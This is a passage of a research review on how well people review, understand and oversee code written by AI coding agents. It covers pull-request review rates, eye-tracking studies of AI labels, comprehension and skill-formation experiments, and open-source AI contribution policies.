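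Pull request records can overstate human review as well as miss it. In crewAI, a maintainer's account posted reviews on 220 of 283 pull requests written by agents, each with a statement that AI agents had produced it. On 162 of those 220, the review was the only comment from anyone other than the author.

Later data suggest that fewer agent requests now go unreviewed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,860 projects to February 2026. The share of merged agent requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for human requests. The AIDev studies above thus describe a period when unreviewed merges were unusually common. But Agarwal and colleagues also cite research by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more agent requests and commented less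 over time. Both findings could be true if more requests get a review but each review is lighter.

Whether these reviews are independent depends on who counts as the author. This table shows the average shares of a project's merged requests over the whole period:

| People who took part in the review | Agent requests | Human requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
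| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Someone other than the author reviewed about 48% of human-written pull requests. For agent-written ones, the share was about 25% if the developer who ran the agent is considered the author, and about 66% if the agent is, because the developer's own review then counts.

For catching faults, a developer's review of their own agent's pull request is probably somewhere between reviewing code they wrote themselves and having a colleague review it. The developer didn't write the code and knows what the agent was supposed to do, so they are well placed to notice when it did something else. But if they forgot to ask for a security check, they will probably forget to look for one too, while a colleague might think of it.

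Projects may also choose what to review based on risk. Among projects that merged some requests without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Tests don't run in the finished product, so leaving them unreviewed looks safe, but a weak test can make the next faulty change look correct.

### Authors who merge their own requests

People also merge their own code without approval. *Merged, Not Measured* compares 1,059 pull requests written by agents, almost all by Devin, with 953 written by people, across five projects. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agent requests and 53% of the human ones. The projects merged 95% of the approved agent requests and 96% of the approved human ones.

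The difference came from unapproved requests, of which the projects merged 12% from agents and 61% from humans. In 88% of those human cases, the request's author merged it. These figures imply that people merged about a quarter of all human requests themselves without approval. Only about 8% of agent requests were merged without approval.

In these projects, agent code had to pass stricter checks before merging than human code did. That may depend on the agent having its own account. If it works through a developer's account, the developer can merge its code as easily as their own. The records can also become ambiguous. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines this problem at a fintech start-up where agents acted through people's accounts and the company used approvals as evidence of compliance.

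### What reviewers discuss

When people do comment on agent code, they most often discuss whether it works correctly, according to Haider and Zimmermann's analysis of 19,450 comments, which Farrag cites. In another analysis, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. Neither result suggests that people who engage with agent code approve it more easily.

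Farrag measured how often reviewers point to existing code outside the change, something automated tests rarely cover. In one case, a reviewer's whole comment on a file an agent had edited was "Use rootedParentOf util function." That function already existed in a file the agent hadn't touched. The agent's version might have passed every test and still left the project with two pieces of code to maintain for the same job.

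Farrag's automatic method flagged 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests as naming existing code in this way. It missed about 40% of such comments and wrongly flagged some others, and correcting for both errors gives roughly 9%. The comments were more common in larger projects, which have more existing code to point to.

Farrag expected agents to need more of these pointers than people, since an agent may see only part of a project. The evidence for this was weak, because comments on human requests followed a similar pattern and the small difference depended on how Farrag analysed the data. Reviewers seem to contribute this kind of knowledge whoever wrote the code, and a project loses it when nobody else reads the request.

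### What reviewers say they need

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Nearly 65% said they initially trusted the AI-written ones less, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. Some of the largest differences concerned what they counted as enough evidence and what they would do if they couldn't verify part of a change in time:

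| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| **Enough evidence to approve** | | |
| Tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| The reviewer can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| **If part of the change remains uncertain** | | |
| Approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Block approval until the doubt is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |

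Respondents were less willing to accept tests as sufficient evidence for AI code than for human code, but more of them said they ran or inspected tests when checking its complicated parts (65%, compared with 52% for human code). These findings are compatible because an agent can build the same misinterpretation of a requirement into both the code and its test, and the test will then pass. Running the test is still useful, but someone also has to work out what it should have checked.

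These answers describe intentions. Respondents compared the two kinds of request side by side, which may have encouraged them to report a difference. People who care about reviewing AI code were also probably more likely to answer.

The answers fit some of the behaviour in the field, such as the lower merge rate for Claude Code and the lower approval rate for Devin. They are harder to reconcile with the many agent pull requests from 2025 that show no human review. One explanation is that respondents said they gave higher priority to running AI code on their own machines and lower priority to writing feedback. Unlike written feedback, running code locally leaves no trace on GitHub. A reviewer with these priorities could therefore check agent code more thoroughly while appearing to do less, but the GitHub record would look the same if they had merged the code without looking at it.

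Respondents also wanted to know who would take responsibility for AI code. Unclear ownership was a reason to stop reviewing AI-written code for 29.3% of them, while 14.6% said the same of human-written code. About a third wanted AI-written pull requests to include a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change", twice the share who wanted one for human-written pull requests. An agent can also write that statement, so a reviewer may still need to ask the developer how the code works.

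## What reviewers look at when code is labelled as AI-generated

In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, most practitioners said they were more demanding with AI-written code. GitHub records show who approved a pull request but not how closely they read it. Eye tracking is one way to check such claims, because it records where people look and for how long. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed code. They looked longer at code they believed an AI had written, but their eyes moved across it in much the same way.

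### Human code with an AI label

The reviewers had seven years of industry experience on average. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. Khojah and colleagues based the files on two popular open-source projects, using versions from before October 2021 to make sure people had written the code. They labelled some passages as the work of CodeForgeAI, a fictitious AI tool. The label was a comment giving the tool's name, a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. The code editor highlighted both the label and the passage.

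Khojah and colleagues asked reviewers to imagine working for a company that let staff generate code with this tool as long as they labelled it. Each reviewer saw labels in two of the four files. Half of the reviewers saw a given passage with the label, and the other half saw the same code without it.

The code in the experiment was the same with and without the AI-generated label, so its quality can't explain any difference in how reviewers treated it. This isolates the effect of what reviewers believed about the code's origin. At a real company, reviewers might also spend longer on an agent's code because it is harder to read or has more faults.

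But the labelled version also had highlighting and a prompt that the unlabelled version lacked, and either could attract attention regardless of who had written the code. A highlighted note naming a human author would have been a closer comparison. The company's imaginary policy also implied that people had written all the unlabelled code, so some of the difference could come from reviewers relaxing when they saw no label.

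### Longer looks and similar eye movements

A fixation is a moment when the eye rests on one point, here for more than 200 milliseconds. The total duration of the fixations on a passage shows how long someone spent looking at it. A saccade is the quick jump from one fixation to the next. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of thorough, line-by-line reading and long ones as a sign of skimming.

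The researchers estimated the label's effects with a Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior assumptions (deliberately weak ones here) to calculate how probable different effects are. On a logarithmic scale, the estimated effect on fixation time was 0.33, with a 95% probability that it was between 0.09 and 0.56. This means the label increased looking time by about 39% (e^0.33 ≈ 1.39), with a plausible range of 9% to 75%. The effect could differ between passages, so 39% isn't necessarily the average for all seven that carried labels.

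The study's headline figure, an increase of up to 60% in reading time, comes from a single 25-line passage, where the label raised the time from 25 seconds to about 40. On a six-line passage with nested conditions, the time rose from 15 seconds to about 20. The label made no meaningful difference for very short pieces of code. The estimates for individual passages are uncertain, partly because people read at different speeds.

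The label's estimated effect on the length of saccades, the eye's jumps between points, was 0.01, with a range from −0.07 to 0.10. The jumps could therefore have been from 7% shorter to 11% longer with the label. A typical jump covered about 100 pixels and a word took up 20 to 25, so the label probably changed the jumps by half a word at most.

Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers took more time but were no more thorough. This holds only if jump length is a good measure of thoroughness. Someone who reads a passage twice in the same way doubles their fixation time without changing their average jump length, but most people would call that a more thorough review. Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) also interpret short jumps differently in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, where they expected them from reviewers who distrusted the author and therefore searched the code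 less efficiently.

### How reviewers used the prompt

In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 reviewers said the label hadn't changed their approach or criteria. One engineer said, "Pretty soon, I just decided that it's all code." These reviewers still tended to give the prompt or the labelled code a quick extra check.

The other 12 reviewers changed their criteria according to how much they trusted AI. Those who trusted it more expected its logic to be sound, so they concentrated on readability and on whether the code matched the rest of the project, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic.

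Fourteen reviewers used the prompt to guide their review. Five treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to see whether they matched. Seven treated it as documentation, usually reading it first to learn what the code was for, and two did both.

Comparing the code with the prompt can reveal some mistakes. One labelled function converted Celsius to Kelvin, as its prompt requested, but the description inside the function mentioned Fahrenheit. The comparison doesn't help when the prompt leaves out a requirement. Incomplete comments posed the same problem in Kaufman and Murali's experiment.

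### Whether longer looks find more faults

Khojah and colleagues didn't score how many faults reviewers found, which is the main limit of their experiment. They planted faults, such as a wrong variable or function call, in both labelled and unlabelled code, but only to make the review realistic, and they told reviewers that the study wasn't a test of their performance. The extra time may have helped reviewers find more faults, or they may have spent it rereading correct code. Reviewers commented on each file, so a later analysis could perhaps count the planted faults they mentioned.

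Three other eye-tracking experiments did measure how well participants performed. Bertram and colleagues asked ten students to accept or reject six bug fixes in a Java charting project. The researchers presented each fix as the work of either a human developer or an automated repair program, a kind of tool that predates today's language models.

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 participants, mostly students, three Java programs in which Copilot had written faulty code. They told only half the participants where the code came from, then counted how many of the 12 bugs each person fixed.

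In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had 37 students review fixes to the same charting project, labelled as high or low priority and as the work of a senior or junior developer. The paper briefly describes participants working with either a colleague or Copilot, but it analyses results only for priority and seniority, not for AI labels.

| Experiment | Labels compared | Average time per task | Success |
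|---|---|---|---|
| Bertram and colleagues | Machine or human author | 348 or 350 seconds in total | 65% or 60% judged correctly |
| Tang and colleagues | Told or not told that AI wrote the code | 254 or 207 seconds of fixations | 58% or 45% of bugs fixed |
| Yabesi and colleagues | High or low priority | 271 or 236 seconds of fixations | 70% or 63% judged correctly |
| Yabesi and colleagues | Senior or junior author | 257 or 252 seconds of fixations | 68% or 65% judged correctly |

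Only Tang and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in success (p = 0.04). The informed participants fixed about seven of the 12 bugs on average, while the others fixed just over five. Extra attention may not fully explain the difference, because the informed group also seemed to use Copilot more while making repairs (p = 0.09). All participants were asked to check and repair the code, so they were already looking for faults. A busy reviewer who expects a change to work might respond differently to the same information.

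In Yabesi and colleagues' experiment, the high-priority label increased reviewers' fixation time by 15% (p = 0.03), but its effect on their accuracy was unclear. Treating the 222 reviews as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy from about 5 percentage points worse to 19 points better, so the experiment was too small to rule out a useful improvement.

Bertram and colleagues found no significant difference in time, accuracy or the length of saccades, but they had only about 30 reviews for each label. They also reported that people looked less at the code and more at the tests when they thought a machine had written the code. That evidence is shaky, because the main statistic they give for the shift, F(1,5) = 2.149, corresponds to a p value of about 0.2, although they report one below 0.05. Khojah and colleagues' reviewers had no tests to look at, so their experiment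 couldn't detect such a shift.

A much larger experiment measured decisions instead of eye movements. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to accept or reject a suggested code revision. The suggestion was sometimes wrong, and it was labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on how often participants accepted correct or incorrect suggestions, but they accepted more incorrect suggestions when the code was complex.

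In Khojah and colleagues' study, the label also added the most time when the code was complex. If that time helped people find faults, an AI label should have made them somewhat less likely to accept incorrect suggestions in complex code. Singh and colleagues found no statistical evidence that it did. The label may still have had an effect too small to detect, and accepting or rejecting one suggestion is a narrower task than reviewing a whole file.

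A label can also change decisions without improving them. In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (Huang, Leach and colleagues, 2020), 37 students reviewed pull requests inside a brain scanner and were less likely to accept those labelled as machine-written. A reviewer who rejects more code, good and bad alike, reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance.

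### Whether labels would improve oversight

One argument for labels is that reviewers often can't recognise AI code unaided. Tang and colleagues didn't tell 14 of their participants that an AI had written the code, and 11 of those 14 said they hadn't realised it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends putting a record of origin where people review the code, so they don't have to guess. A record that remains after the merge can also help a team investigating a failure work out whether the fault arose when the AI generated the code or when somebody changed it later.

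According to the same work, a label doesn't verify anything. A single label also poorly describes a pull request that combines human code, generated code, generated tests and later human repairs. If the label disappears during the merge, the remaining history is misleading.

Missing labels could also do harm. If reviewers assume unlabelled code is human-written and check it less carefully, an agent's code will get less attention when its developer forgets or chooses not to label it. Projects that require disclosure therefore depend on developers to be honest and keep good records.

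By the time a reviewer sees the label, the developer has had a chance to check the code. In *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (Al Madi, 2022), programmers made fewer and shorter fixations when working with Copilot than with a human partner. This is compatible with Khojah and colleagues' results, because Al Madi's programmers were writing code rather than reviewing it, and the code itself differed. But the extra time a reviewer spends may have to make up for a check the developer skipped, and developers don't always find the faults in their own AI-assisted code.

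This evidence suggests that labels are probably worth having, mainly because it is hard to tell from the code alone whether AI wrote it. Relying on the extra time reviewers spend looking at labelled code as a safeguard would be risky, since only one small experiment links knowing the code's origin to fixing more faults.

### When most code carries the label

The labels in Khojah and colleagues' experiment marked a few short passages, but at some companies they would cover most new code. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) analysed 3.52 million changes that a large technology company made between April 2025 and April 2026. LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, reported on the study and said that by March 2026, AI had produced more than two-thirds of the submitted lines whose origin the company knew.

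If reviewers spent 39% longer on every labelled line and two thirds of the lines had labels, their total looking time would rise by about 26%. That is a lot of extra time when it is unclear how many more faults they would catch. The extra attention may also fade, because people who see the same label on most of their work for months could easily stop noticing it. Khojah and colleagues found no clear effect of file order or earlier exposure to labels on fixation time, but their sessions lasted only an hour.

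LeadDev also reports that AI-generated changes at the company drew 1.39 times as many review comments and 1.92 times as many blocking threads (discussions that hold up a merge). Those changes may have had more problems, or reviewers may have been stricter because they knew or guessed that AI had written the code. Company records can't easily separate these explanations, so experiments with identical code are still useful.

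Once most code has the same label, the label no longer helps reviewers decide where to look first. The company in the C++ study records the origin of code byte by byte, so it can calculate the AI-written share of each change. But a change that is 70% AI-written is hard to prioritise if nobody knows which parts a person has checked.

More specific information could be more useful than an AI label. Rahman and colleagues suggest that review tools distinguish an AI's claims about its code from evidence that a person has validated. Singh and colleagues recommend pointing out complex code, where their participants accepted more mistakes. Khojah and colleagues suggest making the prompt available to reviewers who want it and replacing general advice to be careful with specific instructions on what to verify. They also propose limiting how much generated code people submit at once. For a 2,000-line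 change from an agent, a note identifying the 50 lines that handle passwords, and whether anyone has tested them, would probably help a reviewer more than an AI label on the whole change.

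## Whether developers understand the code they produced with AI

A reviewer who doubts an AI-written change can ask the developer who submitted it how it works, but this only helps if the developer knows. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested how well people understood code they had just produced with a chatbot, compared with code they had written themselves and code that was new to them.

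### Searching for planted changes

The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers who knew some Java. The three short tasks were to remove a line break from the end of a text, turn percentages into grades and calculate invoices. Each participant wrote code for one task without AI and for another with a chat assistant that ran Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. For the third, they only read the description. The researchers varied which task each person did with AI, and the finished code had to pass their tests.

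The experimenter then planted small faults, called mutations, in the code. For example, suppose a participant's grade calculator contained these lines:

```java
if (percent >= 90) {
    grade = "A";
} else if (percent >= 75) {
    grade = "B";
} else {
    grade = "C";
}
```

If the experimenter deletes the first `else`, the program still compiles, but a student with 95% now gets a B. The program sets the grade to A, then checks the next condition, which is also true because 95 is at least 75, and replaces the A with a B.

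Participants looked for four mutations in each of their own two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. They hadn't known about the search beforehand, so they had no reason to study their code unusually closely.

| | Self-written code | Code produced with AI | Unfamiliar code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average length of the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
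| Seconds per mutation, adjusted (95% confidence interval) | 32.5 (27.0 to 39.3) | 41.6 (34.4 to 50.1) | 87.2 (72.2 to 105.2) |
| Markings that were wrong | 3 of 127 | 4 of 116 | 17 of 134 |

Participants needed about 22% less time per mutation in self-written code than in code they had produced with AI (p = 0.043). The 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 38% less, so the true difference could be negligible or fairly large. Participants also found 8.5 percentage points more of the mutations in self-written code, or 12 more across all 35 people. Oertel and colleagues didn't test that difference separately.

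The difference between AI-assisted and unfamiliar code is much clearer, with participants spending 52% less time per mutation on AI-assisted code (p < 0.001). They took about 2.7 times as long on unfamiliar code as on their own, although one sentence in the paper reverses this comparison and reports that they took 268% longer on their own code.

### Closer to their own code than to a stranger's

By these measures, people understood AI-assisted code more like their own code than like unfamiliar code. Detection was 21.6 points higher for self-written code than for unfamiliar code, and AI-assisted code had about 60% of that advantage. It also had about 83% of self-written code's advantage in time per mutation.

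Part of this may come from having worked on the problem rather than from knowing the code. Participants had spent about 15 minutes on the AI-assisted task but had only read the description of the third task. A fairer comparison would have people solve a problem and then search someone else's solution to it.

Memory also played a large part. Participants said they found 59% of the mutations in self-written code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in AI-assisted code. This reliance on memory makes the experiment less like ordinary oversight. If a model's first version already contains a fault, the developer has no correct version to remember and has to work out what the code should do. Developers also return to code months later, when they may have forgotten it whether or not they wrote it with AI.

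The loss of understanding was small compared with the time saved, a tradeoff that is good for a prototype but possibly terrible for a payment system. AI cut the average programming time from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds. With AI, the later search for mutations took 30 seconds longer, and every three participants missed about one more mutation between them.

Participants took longer to find mutations when more of their final code came from the model and when they had pasted more of the task description into their prompts. Using more of the model's code was therefore associated with weaker understanding, but participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the model's code may not have caused the difference.

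When they rated their understanding of the two programs before the search, 18 of 33 participants noticed no difference, and 12 rated their understanding of the self-written code higher. Participants also didn't check the AI-assisted code noticeably more than their own. In the recordings, 27 ran the test suite on the AI-assisted code and 25 ran it on their own. One described the check as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

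Coding agents may further reduce developers' understanding of their code because they leave people even less to write. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, 54 students built a browser game with either an agent that edited their files or a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent users completed more of the game but scored over 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, some of which tested memory, such as which functions the program contained. They did worse on three of the four question types, but not on questions about what would happen if part of the code changed, which are probably the closest to debugging.

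Both groups then had to extend their games using only the limited chatbot. The agent users did slightly better, apparently because they started with more complete programs. Once the researchers adjusted for that head start, the agent users did worse.

Experiments disagree on whether using AI reduces comprehension. Oertel and colleagues cite one by Alakmeh and colleagues, with 21 people, that found no major difference between working with and without it.

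### Learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied whether programmers gain skills that carry over to their next program, which is different from understanding the current one. The 52 participants had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that keeps counting while other functions run. Everyone had instructions and web search. Half, chosen at random, also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write complete, correct solutions.

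In an early pilot, 35% of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI did so anyway, so the researchers eventually switched to another recruitment platform and watched screen recordings.

Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind Trio. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.01), and the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 7 points. Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17%. The research was part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Anthropic's summary gives average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. But 4.15 out of 27 is about 15 percentage points, so one of the published figures must be slightly off.

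The gap was largest on debugging questions, although the researchers hadn't planned to analyze question types separately. They suggest that people without AI learned from their mistakes. The median participant in that group ran into three errors and had to resolve them without an assistant, while the median participant in the AI group ran into one.

The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). The time limit may have hidden part of the benefit, since four of the 26 people without AI didn't finish the second task and everyone with AI did. Some people also spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. AI saved much more time in Oertel and colleagues' experiment, where nobody had to learn a new library.

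The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people would remember a month later. Participants also had less reason to learn Trio than if they had needed it for their jobs. The experiment measured how well people learned something new, so it isn't evidence that AI makes programmers lose skills they already have.

### Asking for code and asking for explanations

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns:

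| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
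| Repeatedly had the AI debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. This suggests that people can use AI without learning less, as long as they use it to understand the code.

The comparison between patterns is much weaker than the one between people with and without AI. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the group with AI or the group without it started out with far more knowledge or motivation, but participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who already understood similar libraries could ask good conceptual questions and would probably have done well on the quiz anyway, while those who were lost had more reason to hand over the work. The pattern with the highest average score also included only two people.

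Typing out the AI's code instead of pasting it didn't seem to help people understand it. The nine people who typed it had similar quiz scores to the nine who pasted it, and they took about as long as people who worked without AI.

Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign different kinds of AI help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes one by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Access to a standard GPT-4 tutor lowered students' scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions showed no detectable loss.

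Using AI can also improve how well people perform without it. Fan cites an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later.

### Slower progress on Codeforces

In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) looked for signs that AI slows learning over several years, which an hour-long experiment can't show. The study covered 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people practise and compete at programming. The site doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao inferred it from practice submissions between 2018 and 2025. People got a higher score for AI-style practice if they solved more problems on the first attempt, needed fewer attempts overall and made fewer quick retries after a failure.

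Yao then looked at how much contest ratings, which work like chess ratings, had risen since ChatGPT's release among 6,690 users who had stayed active. Some had taken part in two elite contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics, which supervise their finals and don't allow AI.

Among the 5,283 users with no link to these contests, a practice score one standard deviation higher was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller (95% confidence interval 11 to 25). Among the 1,407 elite contestants, the gain was about 4 points smaller (interval from 16 points smaller to 9 points larger). The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048).

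Yao suggests that qualifying rounds filter out people who let AI replace their practice and admit those who use it to practise better. The ICPC results loosely fit this explanation. Among contestants who had started competing after GitHub Copilot's preview release, those whose practice had become more AI-like were on slightly higher-scoring teams. Each standard deviation of change towards AI-like practice was associated with about 0.12 more problems solved, where the average was 4.8 (p = 0.055).

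The practice score may not capture AI use well. Established users' practice didn't change abruptly when ChatGPT came out. Newer users solved more problems on the first attempt than earlier users did, except on the easiest problems, where AI was most likely to supply a correct answer. Changing habits among newcomers could explain this at least as well as AI use does.

The contrast between the groups is also fragile. Elite contestants were more likely to become inactive and drop out of the analysis, and under the loosest activity requirement, AI-style practice was associated with smaller gains among them too. The 18-point shortfall is small compared with the average gain of about 300 points and the wide variation in gains. And because ratings are relative, they would not fall if AI slowed everyone's learning equally.

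### Cognitive debt at work

Developers' own accounts are also mixed. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri et al., 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers, and about 37% described using AI for work they previously could not do. Some said they had learned new skills with it. But most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said learning with AI tended to be shallower than learning through reading, research and trial and error.

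Practitioners have started to call the loss of understanding "cognitive debt" or "comprehension debt". *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich et al., 2026) defines cognitive debt as the gap between what a person or team understands about their software and what they need to understand to work on it. By this definition, one developer's ignorance isn't necessarily a problem if a colleague can supply the missing knowledge.

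The review covers 76 texts on cognitive debt, mostly articles and blog posts by practitioners. People who write about cognitive debt are more likely than others to have noticed it, and the review deliberately gives no frequencies. It can therefore show what the problem looks like at work, but not how common it is.

In these accounts, cognitive debt goes unnoticed until somebody has to change, explain or repair the software. Developers avoid parts of the system they no longer trust, or paste an error message into an AI chat without first thinking about the cause. The few people who still understand the difficult parts end up with more of the work. One author contrasts a ten-minute repair by someone who knows the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does, though these times are illustrative, not measured.

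Practitioners suggest several ways to prevent or reduce the debt:

- **Comprehension gates:** developers have to explain a change, including how it could fail, before they merge it. One proposed setup has an agent quiz the developer and block the commit until they can explain the code.
- **Smaller changes:** developers generate no more code than they can review in one sitting.
- **Written reasons:** the team records why it chose a design and which assumptions it made.
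- **Shared knowledge:** developers walk colleagues through AI-written code and take turns being responsible for different parts of the system.

Tavantzis and colleagues collected these suggestions but didn't test them. Comprehension gates resemble the most successful pattern in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, but only two people followed it. Some practitioners also recommend typing out generated code to build understanding. This is harder to support, because people who did so in the experiment scored no better than those who pasted it.

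Tavantzis and colleagues advise companies not to use comprehension scores to judge individual developers, who might then hide what they don't know.

An alternative is to accept that people won't understand all the code. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and surveyed another 80. They describe an emerging idea called regenerative software, in which a team keeps the specifications, tests and infrastructure it needs to rebuild the code on demand. Developers would then have less reason to understand every line, but someone would still have to judge whether the specifications and tests were right. Lyu and colleagues also found that teams can come to treat tests as the standard of correctness simply because the tests exist.

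### From less understanding to weaker oversight

The argument that AI-written code weakens human oversight depends on a chain of claims, and researchers have measured only part of it.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Developers understand code less well when AI helps them produce it | Measured in short experiments, with mixed results |
| They therefore find fewer of its faults | Partly measured, using planted changes |
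| They therefore depend more on AI to find faults | Not measured |

Oertel and colleagues measured understanding by fault-finding, so their experiment can't show that weaker understanding caused people to miss faults. It also didn't test whether developers notice faults that the AI introduced.

The evidence for growing dependence on AI is mostly anecdotal. Tavantzis and colleagues suggest that developers who no longer understand their systems may hand more decisions to AI and so understand even less, but they say this loop still needs research. The Hamburg students who kept sending failed code back to the chatbot behaved similarly, as did the four people in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who relied on AI for debugging. But neither study shows that earlier AI use caused their lack of understanding.

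A study of colonoscopies cited by Yao may provide a parallel from medicine. After doctors started using AI, their detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in procedures without it. No comparable study appears to have measured how well professional developers find faults unaided before and after years of working with AI.

Even if developers become more dependent on AI, their software may not get worse. An AI reviewer could find more faults than the developer would have found alone. The danger is greatest when the reviewer misreads a requirement in the same way as the AI that wrote the code, because the developer may then be the only one who could notice the mistake.

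## Rules that require human review and the capacity to carry it out

Open-source maintainers get many changes from people they have never met, so some projects now have rules about how well contributors must understand AI-written code. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined the contribution guidelines of 1,000 popular GitHub projects and found 118 with a policy on AI. Of these, 92 allow AI-assisted contributions and 26 discourage them. Sixty require contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 88 require a human in the loop, a person who oversees the contribution and answers for it.

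The 88 policies differ in what they require. Contributors to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, "must read, review, and understand all AI-assisted output before requesting review". Contributors to Ghostty, a terminal program, must be able to explain their changes without help from AI. But the passage that Hora and Robbes quote from Keras, a machine-learning library, only makes the human author responsible for the code. So probably fewer than 88 projects require someone to have read and understood the code.

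The disclosure count is also broad, since it includes Electron, whose maintainers only "encourage" disclosure. Other projects require it when AI wrote a "significant" or "substantial" part of the code, but don't define either word.

### What a project can verify

Maintainers can check that the tests pass and that the description mentions AI, but they can't see whether the contributor read the code. If they ask how it works, the contributor can paste the question into a chatbot and send back the answer. A live conversation, like the interviews the programming course held with students about their code, would be harder to fake. But for a project with hundreds of contributors, interviews would use up the time the rule is supposed to save.

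The Python package manager uv bans autonomous agents, but such a ban has the same weakness because an agent can work through a person's account. The maintainers of Terraform, a tool for managing servers, ask agents to identify themselves in the pull request title in return for "expedited processing", but like any disclosure rule, this depends on honesty.

Rules may still be useful even if nobody can verify that contributors follow them. Honest contributors learn what the project expects, and maintainers can close a careless pull request without a long argument. Some projects have added limits that don't depend on honesty, such as closing pull requests automatically, approving contributors in advance, capping the number of requests per person or no longer accepting outside requests. These limits also hinder careful contributors. Hora and Robbes studied the text of the policies, so it is unclear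 whether any of the policies changed how people contribute.

### More code for the same reviewers

A contributor who follows the rules saves maintainers some work, but someone still has to find time to read the code. Companies have the same problem. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 45% of whom called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Half said developers were opening at least 25% more pull requests than before adopting AI tools, and 67% said pull requests had become larger.

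CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. It has a commercial interest in the finding about bottlenecks and in the finding that 47% of respondents' organisations rely on coding agents to review code the same agents wrote.

Of the respondents, 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail. By that account, many professional reviewers couldn't meet the standard of Docusaurus, a website builder whose contributors should be able to explain every line.

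A survey by Sonar, which also sells code review tools, gives a lower figure for checking. It found that 96% of developers didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet fewer than half said they reviewed it before committing it, according to ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’*. The two surveys can both be right, because a developer may commit code unread and review it at the pull request. Sonar also found that 38% thought AI code took more effort to review than a colleague's. The survey results in the article don't establish that this effort is why developers skip the check, although the headline presents it as the reason.

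Cortex's *A practical guide to risk-based code review* cites a study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco, in which reviewers caught far fewer defects when they read faster than about 500 lines an hour. If ten developers each produce 500 lines a week, and each line is read once by a colleague at that speed, review takes the team ten hours a week.
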